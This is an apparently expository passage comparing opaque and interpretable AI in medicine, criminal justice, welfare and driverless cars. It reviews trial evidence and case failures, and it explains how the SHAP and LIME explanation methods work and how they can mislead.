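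Most users cannot assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need to know the system's main components, the important design choices and the problems its developers expect. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency. Somebody has to know enough about the system to work out how it might fail, even if nobody can follow each calculation.

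### From accurate outputs to healthier patients

The mastectomy trials London cites also measured what happened to patients, while a typical test of a diagnostic model measures only whether its answers are right. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that better answers may not lead to better health, because doctors and patients have to interpret them and decide what to do. They accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque models. But the comparison doesn't settle whether readable models are better.

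One obstacle is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Hatherley and colleagues cite research that finds it more often among experts, among people who have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque. This aversion could make a readable model more useful than a more accurate opaque one. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 cases of a disease. An opaque model detects 90 of them, but the doctors act on only 60 per cent of those warnings, so 54 patients benefit. A readable model detects 80, and the doctors act on 75 per cent of those warnings, so 60 benefit. The readable model helps more patients as long as doctors act on more than 67.5 per cent of its correct warnings.

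Accuracy may also matter less to doctors than developers assume. In a 2019 study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a program to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that the second group may care more about why the program chose an area than about its overall accuracy. They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice too. Even if doctors' preference for readable models is irrational, designers may have to respect it, because patients don't benefit from a model that doctors won't use.

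A defender of black boxes can reply that doctors might learn to trust an accurate model with training and experience. Explanations might also help, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate ones can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. People may not use readable models any better. Grote and Buchholz describe experiments in which such models did not improve people's decisions, though most participants were not experts. A readable model does more good only if doctors follow its correct warnings more often without also following more false ones.

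London and his critics agree more than their language suggests. He too wants trials that compare a model with normal care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. If such a trial found that the readable model saved more lives, his argument would support using it. They disagree mainly about what to do before anyone has run the trial. Until then, London would put the burden of proof on people who want to give up accuracy, while Hatherley and colleagues think accuracy alone is too weak a guide to settle the matter.

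### Knowing that and understanding why

A reliable model can justify the belief that a protein has a certain shape without helping anyone understand why. But Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity.

One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of people live on a grid, and each person moves if too few neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would accept a mixed neighbourhood, the grid often becomes heavily segregated. A person can understand this result without knowing how a computer carries out the steps. But the model explains segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that people there move for similar reasons.

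Sullivan compares two opaque neural networks. One classifies skin lesions from photographs, and dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. The other supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces, but the evidence for the biological explanation its developers proposed is weak, and the network may have relied on grooming or the style of the photograph. Sullivan thinks the first network can contribute much more to understanding because of the existing dermatological research.

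Florian Boge, also a philosopher of science, raises a more fundamental problem, which is that a deep learning model is "conceptually too poor" to provide an understanding of mechanisms. Andrews (2024) sets out Boge's argument in *The Immortal Science of ML* before disputing it. A conventional simulation starts with scientists' ideas about what they are studying and uses them to predict data, whereas deep learning starts with the data. The problem is worst in exploratory research, where scientists may not yet have the concepts they need. If a network responds to a feature that nobody has identified, researchers cannot look for evidence about how that feature relates to the world.

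Andrews argues that machine learning is not free of theory, and that people who think it is mistake poor practice for the way the methods have to work. The designers of AlphaFold 2, for example, drew on what biologists knew about how proteins evolve. But no one can tell from this knowledge what else the network has learned.

The retina research supports Boge on one point. The network was successful, but researchers did not learn how male and female eyes differ until they found features they could name. Sullivan can accept this, because she also thinks people need a rough idea of what a model responds to. Her view explains why they don't need to follow every calculation. Once the researchers had named the features, they could test them on new photographs without understanding the rest of the network.

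### Can the facts settle the choice?

Many philosophers think that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral judgement, because either choice can harm people. Grote and Buchholz argue that people can often choose on epistemic grounds alone, by asking which model best serves the pursuit of truth. They say that a trade-off is real only if people cannot have both and neither option is clearly better. If the task and its setting are well defined, one of these conditions may fail.

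For predicting rearrest, people may be able to have both accuracy and transparency, since Rudin's three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. For protein structures, Grote and Buchholz think accuracy is clearly the better choice, because scientists are so far from understanding how proteins fold that they should use the best predictions available and test them by experiment. A trade-off may also disappear over time, if researchers learn which parts of an opaque model matter and build a simpler one that works nearly as well. Some networks can include knowledge from the field. One that classifies lumps in mammograms compares them with stored examples, much as a radiologist might, and is nearly as accurate as the best models.

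This approach works well when a task has one clear aim, but many tasks have several. On the hospital ward, eCARTv5 gave far fewer alarms than NEWS but missed slightly more deteriorating patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the extra alarms do, which is partly a moral question. The mammogram network requires a similar judgement, because somebody has to decide whether "close" to the best accuracy is close enough when the difference may be a missed cancer. Defining the task more precisely would not avoid these judgements, since people would have to make them when writing the definition.

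Grote and Buchholz accept that some trade-offs may have no purely epistemic solution. They also limit their argument to models that learn from labelled examples, leaving out the large models behind chatbots. Those models may have memorised the test questions from the internet, so it is unclear how to measure their accuracy.

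## What has happened when opaque models were put to use?

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is the kind of trial that London calls for. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a commercial program. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network designed for images.

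In the procedure described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the images unaided before turning the marks on. The radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

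Radiologists who had the program found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, and those without it found 262 among 52,872. The radiologists with the program needed 44 per cent fewer readings and raised about as many false alarms, calling back 772 women unnecessarily, compared with 765 in the other group.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents trouble later, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with the program and 93 without it. The trial was designed to show that the program did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson,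 2026) reports a rate 12 per cent lower with the program and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial met its target, but the drop could be due to chance.

Screening with the program found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. It is not yet possible to tell from the trial how many belong to each group. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous type of early cancer, and 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, which suggests that most of them were medically important. The same doubt applies to the program's sensitivity (80.5 per cent, against 73.8 without it), which counts every cancer found at screening as a success.

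Even setting aside the extra cancers, screening was about as safe with little more than half the readings, which matters because many countries are short of breast radiologists. The evidence covers one version of one program, images from one manufacturer's scanners, and mostly experienced readers. A radiologist looked at every image, so MASAI supports a use of black boxes that Rudin already accepts, in which a person can correct the output.

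### Driverless cars

Nobody in a driverless car can correct its mistakes in time. *Thinking Outside the (Black) Box* (Simanaitis, 2019) quotes Holm's forecast that such cars would eventually "produce the best results with respect to traffic injuries and fatalities". To check this, researchers need to count crashes and miles driven, and Waymo is the only American operator that publishes full figures for the miles its cars travel without a driver.

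The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments than human drivers in the same places. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. *Safety Impact*, a page that Waymo updates itself, extends the record to 271.3 million miles by June 2026. On those figures, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58.

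Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Crash rates were hard to compare because operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

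IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks this down by city. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco at 90 per cent. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and use different benchmarks. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used an average for the whole urban area, which may include many quieter streets. The choice of benchmark substantially changes the size of the advantage.

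Empty cars also exaggerate the advantage on injuries. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a certain severity, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference. Empty cars don't explain why driverless cars crash less often or why they lead to fewer property damage claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the number of these claims at 88 per cent below the human level in a study of insurance records.

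Holm's forecast has therefore come true for injuries, at least for one company's cars on city streets. Deaths are still too rare to judge. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate there would be only about three over Waymo's whole record.

Cars with a good average safety record can still fail in ways that careful human drivers rarely do. In late 2025, schools in Austin reported that Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses 19 times, including some after the company had updated its software to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall. The software's complexity may have made the fault harder to fix. An engineer can correct a written rule by rewriting it, but after retraining a network she has to test whether its behaviour has changed.

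The best-known fatal crash was caused instead by ordinary design decisions that a person could have read and questioned before the car went on the road. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her previous path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The safety driver was also looking at a phone.

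### Patterns that nobody meant a model to learn

The pneumonia network, by contrast, never reached patients. It was part of a mid-1990s project to identify patients who could safely recover at home. On one dataset it far outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers held it back because a less accurate system of readable rules had revealed the asthma pattern, which resulted from the intensive care that patients with asthma had received.

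The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew how to remove it, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients. But they worried about the patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women had also received unusually prompt treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers only had to change one weight to remove it, so they chose the regression.

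Simple and complex models alike learned this fault from the records, but the network's complexity kept people from checking it for others. They had reason to worry. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an early form of EBM to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, they saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, so on those records the readable model was no less accurate. The choice was harder in the 1990s, when the more accurate model was the opaque network. Nobody ran the trial with the network, so nobody knows whether its hidden faults would have harmed more patients than its better accuracy would have helped.

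Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees with London that the uncorrected pattern is right for some purposes, such as when an insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed networks that researchers had trained in 2020 to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. They examined 62 studies in detail and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Images of infected and uninfected people often came from different sources, and some of the uninfected people were small children, so a network could score well by telling children from adults.

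Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed the effect of these shortcuts in the same year. Their networks classified new images from their training sources almost perfectly, but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps suggested that the networks were relying partly on marks near the edge of the image, such as the letters that show which side is left. In a cruder test, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the middle of each X-ray, removing most of the lungs, and their networks could still tell the groups apart.

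Complexity is partly to blame here. The badly assembled data created the shortcut, but a formula based on a radiologist's ratings of shadows in each lung could not have used a letter in the corner of the film. Such a formula might not have diagnosed COVID-19 well, however. Two of the tests that exposed the problem, trying images from another hospital and hiding the lungs, work on opaque models, so the developers could have run both before publishing.

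### Secret formulas

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills many hospital patients, but early treatment improves the chance of survival. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning score from Epic, the vendor whose deterioration score did worse than NEWS in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, tested the score on records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alarm level the hospital had chosen, the score missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays.

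The Epic Sepsis Model, which critics of black boxes often cite, was a penalised logistic regression, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes. A penalty during training kept its weights small. Anyone with the formula could have worked out a patient's score, but Epic kept it private, which made the model opaque.

Much of the disagreement about the accuracy of Epic's sepsis score came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic had not made a mistake in its own analysis, but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment. He considered these codes too imprecise to mean much to doctors or patients. The score also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with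 several illnesses, according to a later study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

When Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, STAT News reported that the company had changed the definition of sepsis and reduced the influence of doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm based on that order adds little to what she knows. Publishing the formula would have let doctors object to that input years earlier, but they would still have had to test the score at their own hospital to learn how well it worked there.

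COMPAS is the other famous secret score. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, where the data for Rudin's three rules also came from. For about 65 per cent of the defendants, COMPAS correctly predicted whether they would be arrested again within two years. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right for about 67 per cent. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better, as one would expect from Rudin's account of noisy problems. Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants to people recruited online without training in criminal justice. Groups of 20, deciding by majority, were right 67 per cent of the time.

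This is the closest the evidence comes to a direct comparison between a secret model in use and a readable one, and the secret model had no advantage. The comparison covers only one county, and accuracy at a single cut-off is a coarse measure. Even so, a seller who asks a court to trust a formula it cannot see should bear the burden of proof.

Secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it had affected the score, because the weights were private. He could have calculated the effect by hand if the formula had been published.

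The complaint that made COMPAS famous was about race, and a readable formula would not have resolved it. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Dressel and Farid's formula with two inputs had nearly the same imbalance. Black defendants in the county had more recorded convictions and a higher rate of rearrest. A score that predicts rearrest equally well in two groups will usually have a higher false positive rate in the group that is rearrested more often. Rearrest also depends on where the police patrol, so it is an imperfect measure of crime whichever model predicts it.

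### The wrong target

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the clearest example of a bad target in 2019. American hospitals used a commercial score to find the patients with the greatest medical needs and give them extra help, such as more time with specially trained nurses. The score predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had more trouble getting care. Among patients whose score was just high enough to qualify automatically, black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

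The model worked as designed, in that black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs with the same linear method. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Neither complexity nor secrecy explains that difference, since only the target changed. A readable model of cost would have been just as unfair, and people could have questioned whether cost was the right thing to predict without following the calculations.

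Two Dutch cities that wanted to choose which welfare recipients to investigate provide a rough comparison between an opaque model and a readable one. Rotterdam used a model from the consultancy Accenture, built from boosted trees with more than 300 inputs. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts that journalists found the model discriminated by ethnicity, and could examine it only because officials had accidentally sent them key information. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model picked out vulnerable groups too often.

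Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 inputs, none of them race or gender. The city promised in its public register that staff would be able to see which data had led to each decision. It gave the journalists the code and documents when they asked.

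The model still failed. In a test on real applications, with no consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The gap almost disappeared after the city reweighted the training cases. But when the city used the model on all new applications for three months in 2023, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreign ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city abandoned the project that November.

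The training data caused part of the trouble. More than half of the past cases in it were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved the problem of too many investigations, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The labels also depended on the opinions of individual officials, and an EBM, which shows how each input affects the score, cannot show whether an official was right to be suspicious.

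Amsterdam's model was readable but still bad. The city limited the damage by comparing groups before and during the pilot and stopping when the results were poor. Rotterdam could have made the same checks on its boosted trees without being able to read them, but of the two cities, only Amsterdam, which had made the effort to build a readable model, did so.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Complexity accounts for fewer of these failures than critics of black boxes might expect. The X-ray networks learned shortcuts partly because they were complex, and complexity hid whatever else was wrong with the pneumonia network. Epic's score and COMPAS caused trouble mainly because they were secret, though Epic's doubtful target also contributed. Cost and official suspicion would have been bad targets for any model, including a simple one.

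Failures caused by complexity are probably missing from the record more often than other kinds, so their small number there doesn't show that they are rare in general. People hear about a failure only if somebody was able to look for it. Wong and Obermeyer had hospital records to compare with the scores, and anyone can ask whether cost is a good measure of illness. A fault in a network's weights is much harder to notice, particularly if it affects a small group of patients whom nobody has thought to count separately.

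Other biases have the opposite effect. Crashes and scandals make the news, but models usually don't when they work as expected. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows why a list of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of use. Its monthly count of autonomous vehicle incidents rose very slightly between 2014 and 2025, while the rate per million miles fell over the four years for which it had mileage data. Neither trend was statistically significant. Even the average rate, 1.67 incidents per million miles, is doubtful, because the mileage data covered only California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Companies also choose what to disclose. Waymo is the company that publishes its mileage, and its record is good, so that record may be a poor guide to its competitors' safety.

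Hardly any of this evidence compares an opaque model with a readable one in actual use. MASAI compared radiologists who had a network with radiologists who did not. A third group using a readable network, one that compares lumps with stored examples, would have shown whether the benefit depended on opacity. Driving has no readable alternative to test, so human drivers are the right comparison. Many readable models exist for predicting sepsis, rearrest and hospital costs, and researchers can test them on old records without putting anyone at risk, as Dressel and Farid did. But old records cannot show what a nurse or a judge would have done with a score they could read.

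## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

In most experiments, explanations have made people only slightly better at judging individual cases, and often no better at rejecting a model's wrong advice. They seem more useful to developers looking for faults before anyone relies on the model. Some experiments used models that people could read directly, so the disappointing results are not limited to black boxes.

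A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after an opaque model has produced its output. It is usually a heat map for an image, or a list of inputs with a number beside each for a table. SHAP and LIME are the two best-known ways of calculating these numbers.

### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

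Suppose a bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of default. With no information about her, the prediction is the average risk, 10 per cent. With only her income it is 8 per cent, with only her debt it is 16 per cent, and with both it is 12 per cent. Together the two inputs raise the risk by 2 points, but the effect of each depends on which one the model gets first:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
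|---|---|---|
| Income first | 8 − 10 = −2 | 12 − 8 = +4 |
| Debt first | 12 − 16 = −4 | 16 − 10 = +6 |
| Average | −3 | +5 |

SHAP reports the averages. Income contributes −3 points and debt +5, which add up to the change of +2. With more inputs the rule is the same:

contribution of input j = average over all orders of [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that come before j in a given order, and v(S) is the prediction using only those inputs.

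A model normally can't run with an input missing. To find the prediction from income alone, the usual program fills in the debts of many other applicants, one at a time, and averages the predictions. Some of these combinations are unrealistic, such as a tiny income with an enormous debt, but the model's predictions for them still affect the average. The number of possible sets of inputs also grows very quickly, reaching about 10²⁹ for the 97 inputs of eCARTv5. Programs therefore usually work from a sample, although a faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

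LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, fits a simple formula to a small part of a complicated model. It creates perhaps 1,000 variants of the applicant by randomly changing her inputs, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with the variants most like her counting more. The formula might show that, for people like her, each extra £1,000 of debt adds half a point of risk. Somebody has to choose how close a variant must be to count as similar, and a different choice can give a different formula.

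### How explanations can mislead

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The journalists approximated the secret score with a linear formula, found that race mattered in the formula after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. But the real score may depend on age in a way that a linear formula can't capture, in which case race could have mattered in the formula without mattering in COMPAS.

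SHAP avoids one kind of mismatch between explanation and model, because its contributions always add up to the model's actual prediction. But this is weak evidence that the individual contributions are right, since different contributions can have the same total. For example, +10 for income and −8 for debt add up to +2, and so do +3 for income and −1 for debt.

A heat map can look convincing even when it is unfaithful to the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some kinds of heat map changed very little, because they mostly traced the edges in the picture, including the outlines of objects.

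Explanation methods also disagree with one another. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and most had run into this in their own work. Sometimes both methods are right because they measure different things. Suppose each extra £1,000 of debt adds half a point of risk, and an applicant's debt is average. LIME would give debt a steep slope, while SHAP would give it a contribution of about zero, because her debt is no higher than usual. A lender who reads both numbers as "how much debt matters" will think one is wrong.

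A dishonest developer can design a harmful model so that its explanations look harmless. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a model trained on the COMPAS data. The model detected whether a record described a real person or was an artificial variant of the kind LIME creates. It based its predictions only on race for real people, and on a harmless variable for the variants. LIME's explanations are calculated from the variants, so they usually pointed to the harmless variable. The method also worked on SHAP, but less well. An auditor who compared the model's predictions for real black and white defendants would have had a much better chance of noticing the bias.

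Even an explanation that isn't meant to mislead may be less accurate for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied simple models that imitate a black box and found that they matched it more closely for some groups than for others. Zewe (2022), in *In bias we trust?*, writes that the imitations are sometimes less accurate for disadvantaged groups, and gives the example of an admissions officer using a model that predicts which law school applicants will pass the bar exam. If she relied on explanations to decide when to trust the model, she would make more mistakes about applicants from those groups.

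### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

These are reasons to distrust explanations, but they don't show how bad the typical one is. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this by trying to rebuild the model from its explanations. They calculated SHAP contributions for many training cases and averaged them into one curve per input, so that each level of debt, for example, had a typical contribution. For a new case, they added up the values from each curve. If the curves describe the black box well, the total should be close to its prediction.

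They did this for four kinds of black box, including boosted trees and neural networks, on 13 real datasets. On the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP had 0.895. The one rebuilt from LIME had 0.845, below a plain linear model at 0.883. An interpretable model with one smooth curve per input, trained directly on the outcomes, had 0.900.

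Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice. A person who uses the black box with SHAP keeps its higher accuracy, and the explanations contain almost as much predictive information as the interpretable model.

The same numbers can also support Rudin. Someone who reads the SHAP curves learns no more than someone who reads the interpretable model. The black box's extra 0.017 of AUC comes largely from combinations of inputs, which curves for single inputs can't show, as Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge. If the model has learned something false about a combination, such as asthma together with old age, the curves won't reveal it. Across all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. LIME's curves reproduced 54 per cent, which rose to 76 per cent when the researchers rescaled them, because LIME had underestimated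 the size of the effects.

The comparison has other limits. The interpretable model had no pairwise terms, so an EBM might have closed some of the gap. The researchers dropped one dataset because another explanation method failed so badly on it that the result dominated the averages. They also tested averaged curves, whereas a loan officer would normally see the numbers for one applicant. No people took part in the test, and Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty inputs could do well on it and still be useless to a person.

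Common measures of explanation quality may be worse than no measure. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs ranked the intact version above the damaged one only about a third of the time. A team that used these measures to choose an explanation method could easily pick a worse one.

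### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the formula, including how much it added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

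In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the formula with two inputs were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. Everyone would have done better on average by simply accepting the predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. They also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where people with no model did best. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same pattern.

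The researchers suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they added a note to some screens that pointed out unusual apartments, and the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before, possibly because they had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Real software could easily include either change. For example, a hospital could have nurses record their own view of a patient before seeing the score.

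The participants were not estate agents, and the result is based on two unusual apartments, so it may not hold for experts. But it can't be due to an inaccurate explanation, because participants saw the model's actual formula.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied two public policy settings and also found that interpretable models were not generally easier to understand than black boxes. They tested whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked how well people felt they understood it. Like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, they suggest that more information about a model may confuse people.

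### Clinicians and bad advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a similar test on professionals. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heat maps.

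| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The biased model lowered their accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 percentage points of the loss. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss.

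The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, which show a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. The researchers acknowledged that their web survey differed from a clinical setting. They had also focused on clinicians who make treatment decisions, and other clinicians might understand the explanations better.

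Heat maps added little in a smaller study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) counts the study among the more reliable in its field.

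Written explanations have given better results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some had no help, and the others had one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

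The reasoning did not clearly help radiologists catch mistakes, though. When GPT-4 was wrong, those who saw its reasoning accepted its diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw a plain diagnosis did so 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. On cases where the advice was equally good in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect.

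Radiologists also seemed to pay little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8 per cent of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0 per cent if it was not. These percentages come from different cases and only 23 radiologists, so the small difference means little. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot errors, and it did help compared with their third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list accepted a wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

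Some studies find that explanations help people resist bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* reports that when readers and the AI had both been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right answer. A poor explanation may have prompted them to think again. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. That measure combines the two, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching mistakes.

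### What the experiments show together

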